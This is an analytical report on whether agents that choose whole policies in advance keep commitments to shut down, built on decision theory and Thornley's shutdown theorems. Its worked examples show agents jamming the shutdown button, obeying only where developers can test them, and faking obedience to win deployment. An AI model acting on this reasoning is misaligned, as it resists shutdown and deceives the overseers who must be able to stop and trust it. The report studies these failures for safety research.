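# Do agents that choose whole policies in advance keep their commitments to shut down?

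## Choosing a policy in advance, and the problem of shutdown

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theories evaluate single acts. The agent picks the act it now expects to be best, given what it has learned about its situation. A smaller family of theories evaluates policies, which are rules that specify what an agent does in every situation it might meet. An agent that follows one of these theories chooses a policy using its prior (the probabilities it assigned before it observed anything), then follows that policy whatever it later learns.

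Such an agent appeals to anyone who wants to be able to switch off a powerful AI system. If its policy includes shutting down when its operators tell it to, the agent has no later moment at which to go back on that commitment, so it would shut down even with nobody watching it and nothing binding it. This report tests that claim, which few authors make explicitly. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where much of this theory developed, comes close. It warns that an AI system whose later choices conflict with its earlier judgement has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky, and it presents choice by policy as the remedy. Extending this to shutdown is an inference, and a weaker one than it looks, because consistency over time concerns only how an agent's choices fit together, and a perfectly consistent agent might or might not choose to shut down.

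### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the standard definition of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The definition includes competence because an inert machine is easy to make safe but has no use. If developers can only choose between agents that shut down and agents that are useful, some will choose the useful ones.

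Present-day software can meet all three demands when it doesn't represent the possibility of being shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It also has no means of preventing shutdown, so its goals don't affect whether it shuts down. The difficulty begins with agents that can take the button into account and resist shutdown, for instance by copying themselves to other servers or blocking access to their power supply.

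Shutdown compliance, which means shutting down when the instruction arrives, is easily confused with non-interference, which means neither preventing nor causing the instruction. Thornley's formal model separates them. Before anyone presses the button, the agent has three options: Leave, Prevent and Cause. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. Once somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Thornley thus assumes compliance, and his three theorems concern only interference. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often manipulate the button.

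An agent could therefore obey every instruction to shut down and still try to prevent anyone from giving one. It could also leave the shutdown button alone but ignore it when pressed. A policy specifies separately what the agent does before the button is pressed and what it does afterward. A commitment to shut down when told covers only what the agent does after a press, but an operator also needs the agent not to interfere with the button beforehand.

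Corrigibility is a still broader notion. It is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its developers. Soares and colleagues set out the shutdown problem in 2015. According to Thornley's summary, they also required a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, let its developers modify its architecture, and continue to do so as it modifies itself and creates subagents.

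### Causal, updateless and functional decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects it now expects to be best. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a compact version of the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, have the CDT agent choose

the act a that maximises E( V | do(act = a), observation = x ).

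Here V is the value of the outcome, E is the expectation, and x is everything the agent has observed. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the act to a, recalculates everything the act causally affects, and leaves the rest unchanged. So a CDT agent treats its observations as settled and ignores the worlds they rule out. It also holds the past fixed, including any prediction someone has already made about the agent.

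Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the step of taking observations as settled. It is the view that an agent should do what the policy judged best from its prior prescribes, even after learning which situation it is in. In symbols, the agent chooses

the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) × U(π, w), summed over all worlds w.

P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(π, w) is the utility of following policy π in that world. When the agent makes an observation o, it does what the best policy prescribes for o. It does not update P, so a world it now knows to be unreal keeps its full weight in the sum. This is why the agent's choice of policy stays the same after the observation.

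An agent that chooses its policy in advance often acts just as it would if it updated on each observation. Suppose that the agent's policy has no influence on what it observes, and that what happens after an observation depends only on the act the policy prescribes for that observation. The sum then splits into one part per observation, and the agent can maximise each part separately. The act that maximises the part for an observation o is also the act an agent would pick after updating on o, because updating divides every term in that part by the same number, the prior probability of seeing o. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise say that the two methods often agree, and that policy selection does better where they differ, since a policy can always imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, while the reverse is not always possible. The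 methods differ when something in the world responds to the policy itself, such as a predictor or a copy of the agent. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains that an updating agent in such cases cannot commit to a choice that looks bad on its own but belongs to the best policy.

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted the idea behind UDT on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before it had its present name. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and an input X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return an output Y. Dai proposes considering what would follow, in every program the agent cares about, if S returned Y on input X. This includes the effects on programs that run S or something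 logically equivalent to it. The algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities. The agent can ignore a program that never runs S on input X and in which nothing depends logically on the output, but it does not set that program's probability to zero.

In this first version, the agent picks an output for the input it has received rather than a whole policy. Dai switched to what he called global strategy in a February 2010 follow-up, presented in its title as a bug fix. An invented example shows why the change was needed. Two copies of an agent see the labels "1" and "2", and both win a prize if one answers A and the other answers B. A copy that works out only its own output has to guess what the same procedure returns for the other label, whereas a copy that chooses a whole mapping can choose "A for 1, B for 2". McAllister (2011) describes the repaired version in *Wei Dai's Updateless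 Decision Theory*. The algorithm first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without using any input, and then applies the best mapping to whatever input arrives. As long as it remembers that mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. McAllister's version best fits the claim about shutdown because the agent chooses only once.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives a million dollars, and if both defect, each receives a thousand. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 dollars and the other nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her act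 cannot affect her twin's, defects, and leaves with a thousand. An FDT agent reasons that the two of them are running one procedure, which will return one answer in both rooms, and cooperates. Her rule is to choose

the act a that maximises E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ),

where G is a graph of what depends on what, logical dependence included, and FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of her decision procedure on observation x.

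In this form, FDT selects an act for a given observation. Yudkowsky and Soares add in two footnotes that they prefer a formulation that selects a policy and then applies it to the observation, and that, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents. But even the printed formula does not condition on the observation x, which only determines which output of the procedure the agent treats herself as fixing.

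A variant of Newcomb's problem shows the effect. One transparent box holds a thousand dollars. A second transparent box holds a million if a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time expected the agent to leave the thousand after seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full. A CDT agent compares 1,001,000 dollars with 1,000,000 and takes both. An FDT agent compares two procedures for responding to full boxes. One that returns "take one" is worth about 990,000 dollars on average, and one that returns "take both" is worth about 11,000, so the agent leaves the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the case as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects him to pay her afterwards. They sum up the theory by saying that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act".

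*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The first change alone is not enough to produce cooperation with a twin, because in a physical causal model the agent's rule has no effect on the twin's. The same should hold for an operator who formed her expectations before the agent chose its policy. An agent that counts only physical effects will give those expectations no weight, no matter how early it chooses or how much its policy covers. Yudkowsky and Soares concede, however, that nobody yet knows how to infer logical dependence from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

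Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to act as FDT prescribes. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that when the boxes are open, the rational choice is to take both, since this guarantees an extra thousand dollars, even though the people who irrationally take one mostly end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This dispute matters less for shutdown than it might seem, because an operator can rely on a machine that keeps to its policy whether or not philosophers would call it rational. Thornley similarly distinguishes the question of how rational agents behave from the questions of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build agents that behave that way, which he calls constructive decision theory.

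### Planning for one's own later choices

An older literature on sequential choice is about how an agent should treat the choices it will face later. Suppose Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and still get home, but knows that their song makes sailors steer for the rocks. A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether he will stick to it. A myopic Ulysses sails in untied, intending to hold his course, and turns for the rocks when the song begins. A sophisticated chooser first predicts what he will choose later and then chooses the best act now, which is also called backward induction. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even where a fresh choice would go the other way, so a resolute Ulysses sails past the sirens untied.

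Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and readers have interpreted it in more than one way. On one reading, a resolute agent can make a decision now that settles what it will do later. On another, a resolute agent treats being partway through a good plan as a reason to finish it. An agent could fit either description without fitting the other. Authors also use the terms differently. Casper, following another writer, calls an agent "sophisticated" if it treats a series of choices as one decision with several alternatives, which is closer to what most of the literature would call resolute.

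The claim under test is that an agent that chooses by policy will keep its commitments without being bound to them. The need for binding matters to the shutdown problem because backward induction is one of the conditions in Thornley's first theorem. Thornley argues that we can be sure an agent won't manipulate the shutdown button only if we are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. It is therefore natural to look for a solution in agents that use a different rule for their later choices. However, violating a condition only removes a proof that the agent will misbehave, without proving that it will behave well.

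UDT resembles resolute choice but requires only a prior, whereas a resolute agent must have adopted a plan and can be resolute only about what the plan covers. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that plans and dispositions fail in situations nobody foresaw when forming them, while an updateless agent works out in each situation what it would have been right to precommit to. The post also recasts FDT as a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and compares this to loyalty to one's past self. Its author offers this as a less counterintuitive route to the same recommendations, but does not prefer it and thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can really avoid the metaphysics.

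### Three ways of honouring a commitment

The claim about shutdown depends on an ambiguity in the comparison with loyalty. Suppose an agent tells its operators on Monday that it will shut down on Friday if they ask, and on Friday they ask. The agent might comply to keep a promise to people who relied on it. It might be carrying out a plan it adopted on Monday, which it could have done without telling anyone. Or it might comply because shutting down is part of the best policy as judged from its prior, in which case it need not have promised or planned anything.

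UDT guarantees only that the agent follows the best policy, as judged from the prior. Suppose that policy is to announce on Monday that it will shut down, so that the operators relax, and then to keep running on Friday because they have stopped checking. An updateless agent with this policy breaks its promise but acts consistently, because it does what its policy prescribed all along. UDT also has the agent drop a plan it made in haste on Monday if the plan departs from the best policy. The definition that the post takes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) has the agent do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". This means what an earlier self would have committed to if it had worked out the best policy from the prior, and that self may not be the one that spoke to the operators on Monday.

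A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much choosing a policy in advance can differ from keeping one's word. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim a million dollars, unless the victim pays her a thousand. She starts it only if she predicts payment. An FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the blackmail letter, as would someone who had vowed never to give in. But the agent refuses because it calculates that a policy of refusing loses less on average. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a refuser loses 900 dollars on average, while a payer loses a certain thousand. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, refusing would lose more on average and the same agent would pay, whereas someone keeping a vow would still refuse.

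Whether an updateless agent shuts down when told to depends on which policy has the highest expected utility, and the agent's prior and utilities settle that before the operator gives any instruction. If the best policy prescribes shutdown, the agent will shut down even when no one is watching, and nothing it learns later will change that. If the best policy prescribes resistance, the agent will resist just as reliably, whatever the operator shows it, unless the policy already provides for a change of course. The operator therefore needs the best policy, as judged from the prior, to include shutting down and also to leave the shutdown button alone until then.

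## An agent with ordinary preferences and a shutdown button

The simplest test case is an agent that maximises expected utility in a world where nobody predicts what it will do. It has a task to finish, and its operators have a button that stops it. Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't change how this agent behaves. If interfering with the button would increase its expected utility, the agent will interfere whether it plans everything at the start or decides step by step.

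### A worked example

In an invented example, finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and stopping early is worth 4. A press cuts the agent's power, so it has no choice about complying. Before anyone presses the button, the agent can choose among Thornley's three options. If it leaves the button alone (Leave), it expects a press with probability 0.5. It can jam the button (Prevent), which costs 1 and cuts the probability to 0.1. Or it can provoke a press (Cause), which costs 1 and raises the probability to 0.9. The options are worth:

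- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4
- Cause: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6

An agent that plans by backward induction first predicts that it will finish the task if nobody presses the button. It then compares the three options and jams the button. An agent that chooses a policy in advance compares complete plans, such as "leave the button alone, then finish" and "jam the button, then finish". The plans have the same values as the options above, so this agent also chooses to jam the button, and it will keep to that policy when nobody is watching.

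Jamming benefits the agent whenever the loss from jamming is less than 2.4, which is the reduction in the probability of a press (0.4) times the agent's loss from a press (6). Operators could change the outcome by making the button harder to jam or by giving the agent more credit for unfinished work. Each measure would work equally well on both agents.

So far the agent has had no way to disobey. Suppose instead that a press only sends an instruction, which the agent can ignore without penalty. The best policy is then to leave the button alone and ignore any press, which is worth 10. An agent that had to obey would get 7 by leaving the button alone and 8.4 by jamming it. The best policy therefore doesn't include a commitment to obey, and such a commitment would give the agent a reason to jam the button.

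### Why the two methods agree

The agreement doesn't depend on the numbers, because expected utility splits into one part per observation when the agent's policy doesn't affect what it observes. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, concludes from such a split that expected-utility maximisers who update by Bayes' rule are dynamically consistent, meaning that at every later point they still think it best to continue with their original plan.

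A short proof extends this to a series of choices, where early acts affect which later choices come up. Let π be the best policy as judged from the prior, and let n be a choice point that the agent reaches with probability r, greater than zero, if it follows π. The value of the policy is

V(π) = r × W + R,

where W is the expected utility given that the agent reaches n, and R is the contribution of all the courses of events that never pass through n. Suppose that some other way of continuing from n had a higher W. The agent could then have adopted a policy that matches π everywhere else and switches to the better continuation at n. The switch would raise W and leave r and R as they were, so the new policy would beat π, which contradicts the assumption that π was best. The best policy is therefore also best at every point the agent reaches.

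Conversely, if the series of choices is finite, no policy beats the plan that backward induction finds. Replacing any policy's acts at the last choice points with the best acts available there cannot lower the policy's value. Repeating this one step earlier, and so on back to the start, produces the backward-induction plan. Choosing a whole policy in advance can differ from backward induction only in how it breaks ties and in what it prescribes at points the agent has no chance of reaching. If an agent's prior ruled out a press altogether, a policy of obeying the press and a policy of ignoring it would score equally well, so the agent could commit to obeying, but operators could not count on the commitment.

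The proof requires that a switch at n leaves r and R unchanged, so neither the chance of reaching n nor anything that happens elsewhere can depend on what the agent would do at n. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) make a related assumption, which they call act-state independence, and set aside problems that lack it. They compare the "normal form" of a decision problem, in which the agent specifies all its acts in advance, with the "extensive form", in which it specifies each act only on reaching that choice. The two forms are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility, but not for agents that use other rules.

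FDT does not help the agent here either. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT behaves just like CDT if the agent's own action is the only thing that depends on its decision function.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems rest on weaker assumptions than expected utility. The First Theorem concerns what he calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. Its preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, and a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. The theorem has six conditions:

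- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: for each action it could take now, the agent predicts what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
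- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes the lottery neither better nor worse.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

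An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to get if the button isn't pressed over what it expects to get if it is. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably choose Cause.

The three options change only the probability of a press. The agent therefore gets the same thing after a press under each option, except for the record of which option it chose, and the same is true without a press. The two indifference conditions make that record irrelevant. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers no press after one option then prefers it after all three. By Better Chances, this agent prefers options that make a press less likely. Under Backward Induction, it sees Prevent as the lottery with the lowest chance of a press, so it chooses Prevent.

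The First Theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. A short trajectory can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers one trajectory to the other in at least 30.

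Unlike the First Theorem, the Third Theorem covers cases where the agent has to give up utility to manipulate the button. It keeps the conditions of the Second Theorem and adds Pareto Indifference, which makes the agent indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to sometimes accept less utility now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose that his fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether an empty step comes before a shutdown. It will then forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent will give up more utility, and Thornley argues that agents need patience to be useful.

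### Resolute choice in place of backward induction

Backward Induction is a condition of the First Theorem only, so dropping it does not affect the other two. Thornley doubts that dropping it would help even with the first, since an agent that violated it "wouldn't think even one timestep ahead" and would hardly be useful. But a resolute agent does think ahead, because it predicts that it will carry out its plan and uses that prediction to work out what each current action would lead to. Thornley's condition does not require the agent to make its later choices afresh, so a resolute agent seems to satisfy it. If so, the First Theorem already applies to that agent. This is an inference from Thornley's wording, not a claim he makes.

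On a stricter reading of the condition, the theorem's argument still works for whole plans. Suppose a plan starts with Leave and then, if nobody presses the button, continues in a way the agent prefers to shutdown. Changing only the first act to Prevent gives the agent the same two prospects with a lower chance of the worse one, so the agent prefers the new plan. No such Leave plan can therefore be best, and a resolute agent that chooses among these plans will adopt one that starts with Prevent and stick to it.

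Resolute choice makes a difference only when an agent will later want to abandon its plan. Jaffray describes such a case, with an agent that dislikes unknown odds and does not maximise expected utility. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent can accept a fixed bet now or wait for a coin toss and then bet. After heads it can bet on red or, for a slightly higher payout, on black. After tails it has the same choice between red and yellow. Before the toss, the plan "black after heads, yellow after tails" has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix, and it pays slightly more than the fixed bet in every outcome. But once the coin has landed, the agent prefers to bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the fixed bet, while a resolute agent waits for the toss and keeps to its plan.

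An agent with several priors instead of one can run into a similar conflict. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a prediction task for an agent that minimises its worst-case expected loss. Before the agent observes anything, its best rule is to predict 1 whatever it sees, but after any observation, its best choice is to pick 0 or 1 at random.

Neither kind of conflict arises in the worked example. If the button is pressed, the agent has no choices left. If it isn't pressed, the agent still wants to finish the task, as it planned to.

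### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the First Theorem shows about catastrophic risk, but doesn't challenge Backward Induction. He asks whether it is hard to build competent agents that shut down on request when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, and don't try to prevent such requests. In Thornley's model, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may ask. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to.

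A request makes the agent think that a press is more likely and that carrying on is more likely to end in disaster. Many agents will then prefer shutdown. They can satisfy every condition of the theorem, including indifference to button manipulation, and still not want to prevent a press.

For example, suppose that 5 per cent of tasks would end in a disaster that the agent values at −50, and that the rest are worth 10 as before. Operators ask for shutdown in 80 per cent of the disastrous cases and 10 per cent of the others. Before the agent knows whether they will ask, it values carrying on at 7 and stopping at 4. After a request, the probability of disaster rises to about 30 per cent and the value of carrying on falls to about −8, so the agent stops. An updateless agent would also stop. It never revises its prior, but under that prior requests are already more likely in disastrous cases,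 so the best policy is to stop when asked.

A request also changes the histories that the agent compares, because each history now includes the request. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences will not be indifferent between a history in which it defies a request and one in which it complies. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem no longer applies.

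Both effects depend on what the agent cares about. If it valued only finishing the task, and the disaster did not stop it from finishing, the agent would learn nothing from the request except that a press was coming. In the worked example, raising the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 would then double the benefit of jamming the button, from 2.4 to 4.8. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume agents that are badly confused about human preferences, or that care little about them even when people state them emphatically, but he replies that his opponents would have to spell out and defend this assumption. Thornley argues only that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want, and Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

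Thornley also doubts that training could make an agent reliably averse to manipulating the button. The agent might learn to avoid only the tricks that its training covered, or its aversion might fail when the stakes were high enough. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

Thorstad is right that the First Theorem takes as given the agent's preference about the button being pressed. But his model omits cases that operators need covered. It assumes the human can speak before the agent can touch the button, and a request cannot restrain an agent that has already jammed it. Operators will also want to stop machines for ordinary reasons, when no catastrophe threatens and the request gives the agent little evidence about what would happen if it kept running. Where Thorstad's argument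 succeeds, the agent shuts down because it cares about what people want or fear, and it would do so whether it chose its policy in advance or decided when the request came.

### Where the argument could fail

Choosing a policy in advance might still matter for an agent whose goal or prior could be wrong. The agent that stopped on request did so because requests were linked to disasters in its prior and it assigned disasters low utility. An updateless agent whose prior lacked that link would keep ignoring requests even after learning what they meant. An agent unsure of its goal might instead treat an instruction to stop as evidence about that goal, as in a model called the off-switch game.

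The Second Theorem would not hold for agents with incomplete preferences. If an agent had preferences only between trajectories of the same length, it would not rank a longer run above a shorter one, so the First Theorem would not imply that it interferes with the button. Such an agent would also lack the single scale of value that the proof about policies relies on.

The proof would fail if operators switched an agent on only when they predicted that it would obey the button, because the agent's chance of ever facing a press would then depend on what it would do after one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls such problems Newcomblike and models them with "dependants", parts of the environment whose own policies depend on the agent's. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, selecting a policy while conditioning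 on observations does not have the desired effect, so the agent may have to judge its policies from the prior to benefit in such a problem. Because what the agent would do at a choice point can affect its chance of getting there, the best policy may include an act that looks like a mistake once the agent has to perform it.

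## An agent deployed only if it is predicted to comply

If developers switch an agent on only when they predict that it will obey its shutdown button, a policy of obeying the button may be worth more to the agent than one of ignoring it. This is the strongest case for thinking that choosing a policy in advance makes an agent keep a commitment to shut down. It has the same structure as a puzzle about a traveller in a desert.

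### Parfit's hitchhiker

The puzzle comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift to the city if he agrees to withdraw 1,000 dollars there and give it to her. She can't force him to pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing a million dollars.

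A traveller who follows CDT has nothing more to gain from the driver once he reaches the city, so he keeps his money. If he foresees this in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave him there. Even if he wishes he were someone who pays, he would still keep his money when he got to the cash machine.

An updateless traveller compares the two policies as they looked before the driver decided. If he would pay, he loses 1,000 dollars in 99 per cent of cases and a million in the other 1 per cent, an average loss of 10,990 dollars. If he wouldn't pay, he gets a free ride in 1 per cent of cases and loses a million in the rest, an average loss of 990,000 dollars. He therefore pays, even when he is standing safely in the city, because he still counts the case in which the driver leaves him behind at its original probability. Paying would be the better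 policy even if the driver were much worse at detecting lies, as long as she was right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time, because the fare is tiny compared with the value of the rescue.

### Developers in the driver's place

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* nearly applies this reasoning to developers. It describes an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. Extending this example to a shutdown button is this report's inference, and the payoffs that follow are invented.

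If the developers don't deploy the agent, it gets 0. If they do, it gets 10 for uninterrupted work and 4 for obeying a press. Ignoring a press lets it carry on and keep the full 10. A press comes with probability 0.5. The developers deploy the agent only if they expect it to obey, and they predict correctly with probability p, whichever policy it has. The two policies are worth:

- Obey a press: p × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 7p
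- Ignore a press: (1 − p) × 10 = 10(1 − p)

Obeying is the better policy if p is above 10/17 (about 0.59). If the developers predict correctly nine times in ten (p = 0.9), obeying is worth 6.3 and ignoring is worth 1. An updateless agent will then shut down when the button is pressed, even though it knows that it is already running and would get 6 more by continuing.

A CDT agent in the same position ignores the press at any value of p, because it treats the developers' prediction as already fixed and compares 10 with 4. Competent developers will foresee this and usually leave the agent switched off, so its expected value is only 10(1 − p).

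Setting p to 0.9 shows why the earlier proof about policies fails here. An obedient agent then faces a press with probability 0.45, and a disobedient one with probability 0.05. Switching from obeying a press to ignoring it raises the value of what follows the press from 4 to 10. But the switch also makes the agent much less likely to be running when a press occurs, and it reduces the contribution of the cases without a press from 4.5 to 0.5.

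The developers need to be more accurate than the driver because the agent gives up much more by obeying, relative to what it gains from deployment. If obeying is worth C on average to a deployed agent and ignoring is worth D, the threshold is D / (C + D). If the press were certain, C would fall to 4 and the threshold would rise to about 0.71. If the press had probability 0.1, C would rise to 9.4 and the threshold would fall to about 0.52. If the agent disliked being stopped enough, C would fall to zero or below, as it would in this example if stopping were worth −10. No degree of accuracy would then make the agent obey, because it would gain nothing from being deployed and obeying.

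If the developers would deploy the agent whatever they predicted, obeying is worth 7 and ignoring is worth 10, so the updateless agent ignores the button too. Developers under commercial pressure might sometimes do this. Suppose they predict with 90 per cent accuracy but have some chance, c, of deploying the agent whatever they predict. Obeying is then worth 6.3 + 0.7c and ignoring is worth 1 + 9c, so the agent obeys only if c is below about 0.64. An agent that can observe which developers are careless could instead adopt a policy of obeying only the careful ones. The example also assumes that the developers' rule is fixed, but an agent might try to commit to refusing before they choose one, which would make this a bargaining problem.

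### What the prediction has to cover

In this example, the developers decide whether to deploy the agent based only on what they predict it would do after a press. Suppose the agent can also jam the button on the same terms as in the earlier example, where an agent that had to obey got 8.4 by jamming it and 7 by leaving it alone. The agent can commit to obeying any press whether or not it jams the button, so the developers will deploy it equally often either way. An updateless agent will therefore jam the button, and it will keep its commitment to obey but rarely have to act on it.

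The developers could extend their test to cover jamming. If they catch a fraction d of the agents that plan to jam, and never wrongly suspect the others, the jamming policy does worse than the honest one when d is greater than one in six. A fairly weak check would therefore be enough for jamming, but the developers need a check for every kind of interference, because being deployed for passing one check gives an agent no reason to pass the others. Casper separately lists another kind of interference, in which the agent uses subagents to influence whether the button is pressed.

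A similar gap arises when the developers can check only some presses. Suppose that half of all presses come in settings the developers can simulate beforehand, that the rest come in settings they can't, such as late in a long task on a remote server, and that the agent can tell the difference. For a deployed agent, obeying only in the settings they can simulate is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.5, while full obedience is worth 7. If the prediction covers only the simulated settings, the agent does better to obey there and ignore the button everywhere else.

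The updateless agent therefore shuts down when nobody is watching only if the developers' earlier prediction covered what it would do when unwatched. In any situation where the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would do, the earlier proof applies, and the agent chooses as an ordinary maximiser would.

Developers could try to close this gap by making tests indistinguishable from real use, so that any agent, including a CDT agent, has to treat them alike. If a press is equally likely to be a test before deployment or the real thing, obeying has an even chance of gaining a deployment worth at least 7 and an even chance of giving up 6, so a CDT agent would obey too. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that selects policies acts in a sense as if it couldn't tell whether it was in the real situation or in someone's prediction of it. The updateless agent's advantage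 over a CDT agent in this case is that it behaves this way even when it can tell.

### Whether developers can predict the agent

Developers' predictions can be accurate overall without giving an agent a reason to obey. If developers deploy every agent they build and 90 per cent of those agents obey, their implicit prediction that every agent will obey is right 90 per cent of the time. Yet an agent that would ignore the button loses nothing by disobeying, because it is deployed anyway. For obeying to be the better policy, the developers' decision has to depend on the policy of the particular agent they are considering. In the example, 7a must be greater than 10b, where a is the chance that the developers deploy an obedient agent and b is the chance that they deploy a disobedient one, so they must deploy disobedient agents less than 70 per cent as often as obedient ones.

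An agent that would obey has a reason to make this easy to see, but one that would disobey has an even stronger reason to look obedient, since deployment is worth 10 to it and only 7 to the obedient agent. With p at 0.9, honest obedience is worth 6.3, so an agent does better by faking obedience if this deceives the developers more than 63 per cent of the time. Developers who don't understand most of what goes on inside an agent may be unable to tell which kind it is, however long they study it. An agent that understands this will see that they are guessing and that their guess doesn't depend on what it will eventually do.

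The method of prediction also matters. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor need not run the agent's algorithm or represent it in any way. She might rely on the agent's past behavior, or know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat such predictions as mere statistical correlation and recommend the same act as CDT. He reports Abram Demski's suggestion that defenders of FDT could accept this result.

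On that reading, developers who trust a new agent because earlier models obeyed would give it no reason to obey. To give it one, they would have to base the decision to deploy it on something that depends on its own reasoning, such as a simulation of it or a detailed analysis of how it chooses. If they could do that reliably in every setting where someone might press the shutdown button, they could also examine candidates until they found one that obeyed, for whatever reason, without needing it to reason about their prediction.

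### Binding oneself in time

A CDT agent can also obey the shutdown button if it can bind itself early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent that, before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction, is offered a way to bind itself to taking one box. The agent readily accepts, because the commitment causes the predictor to expect one box and so makes the million dollars much more likely.

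The same holds in the deployment example. Suppose p is 0.9 and the agent can install a mechanism that will force it to obey. Before the developers examine the agent, installing the mechanism raises its expected value from 1 to 6.3, so it would give up as much as 5.3 to have it. After they have finished, the mechanism can no longer affect their prediction and would reduce the value of being deployed from 10 to 7, so the agent would decline it and even give up some value to avoid it.

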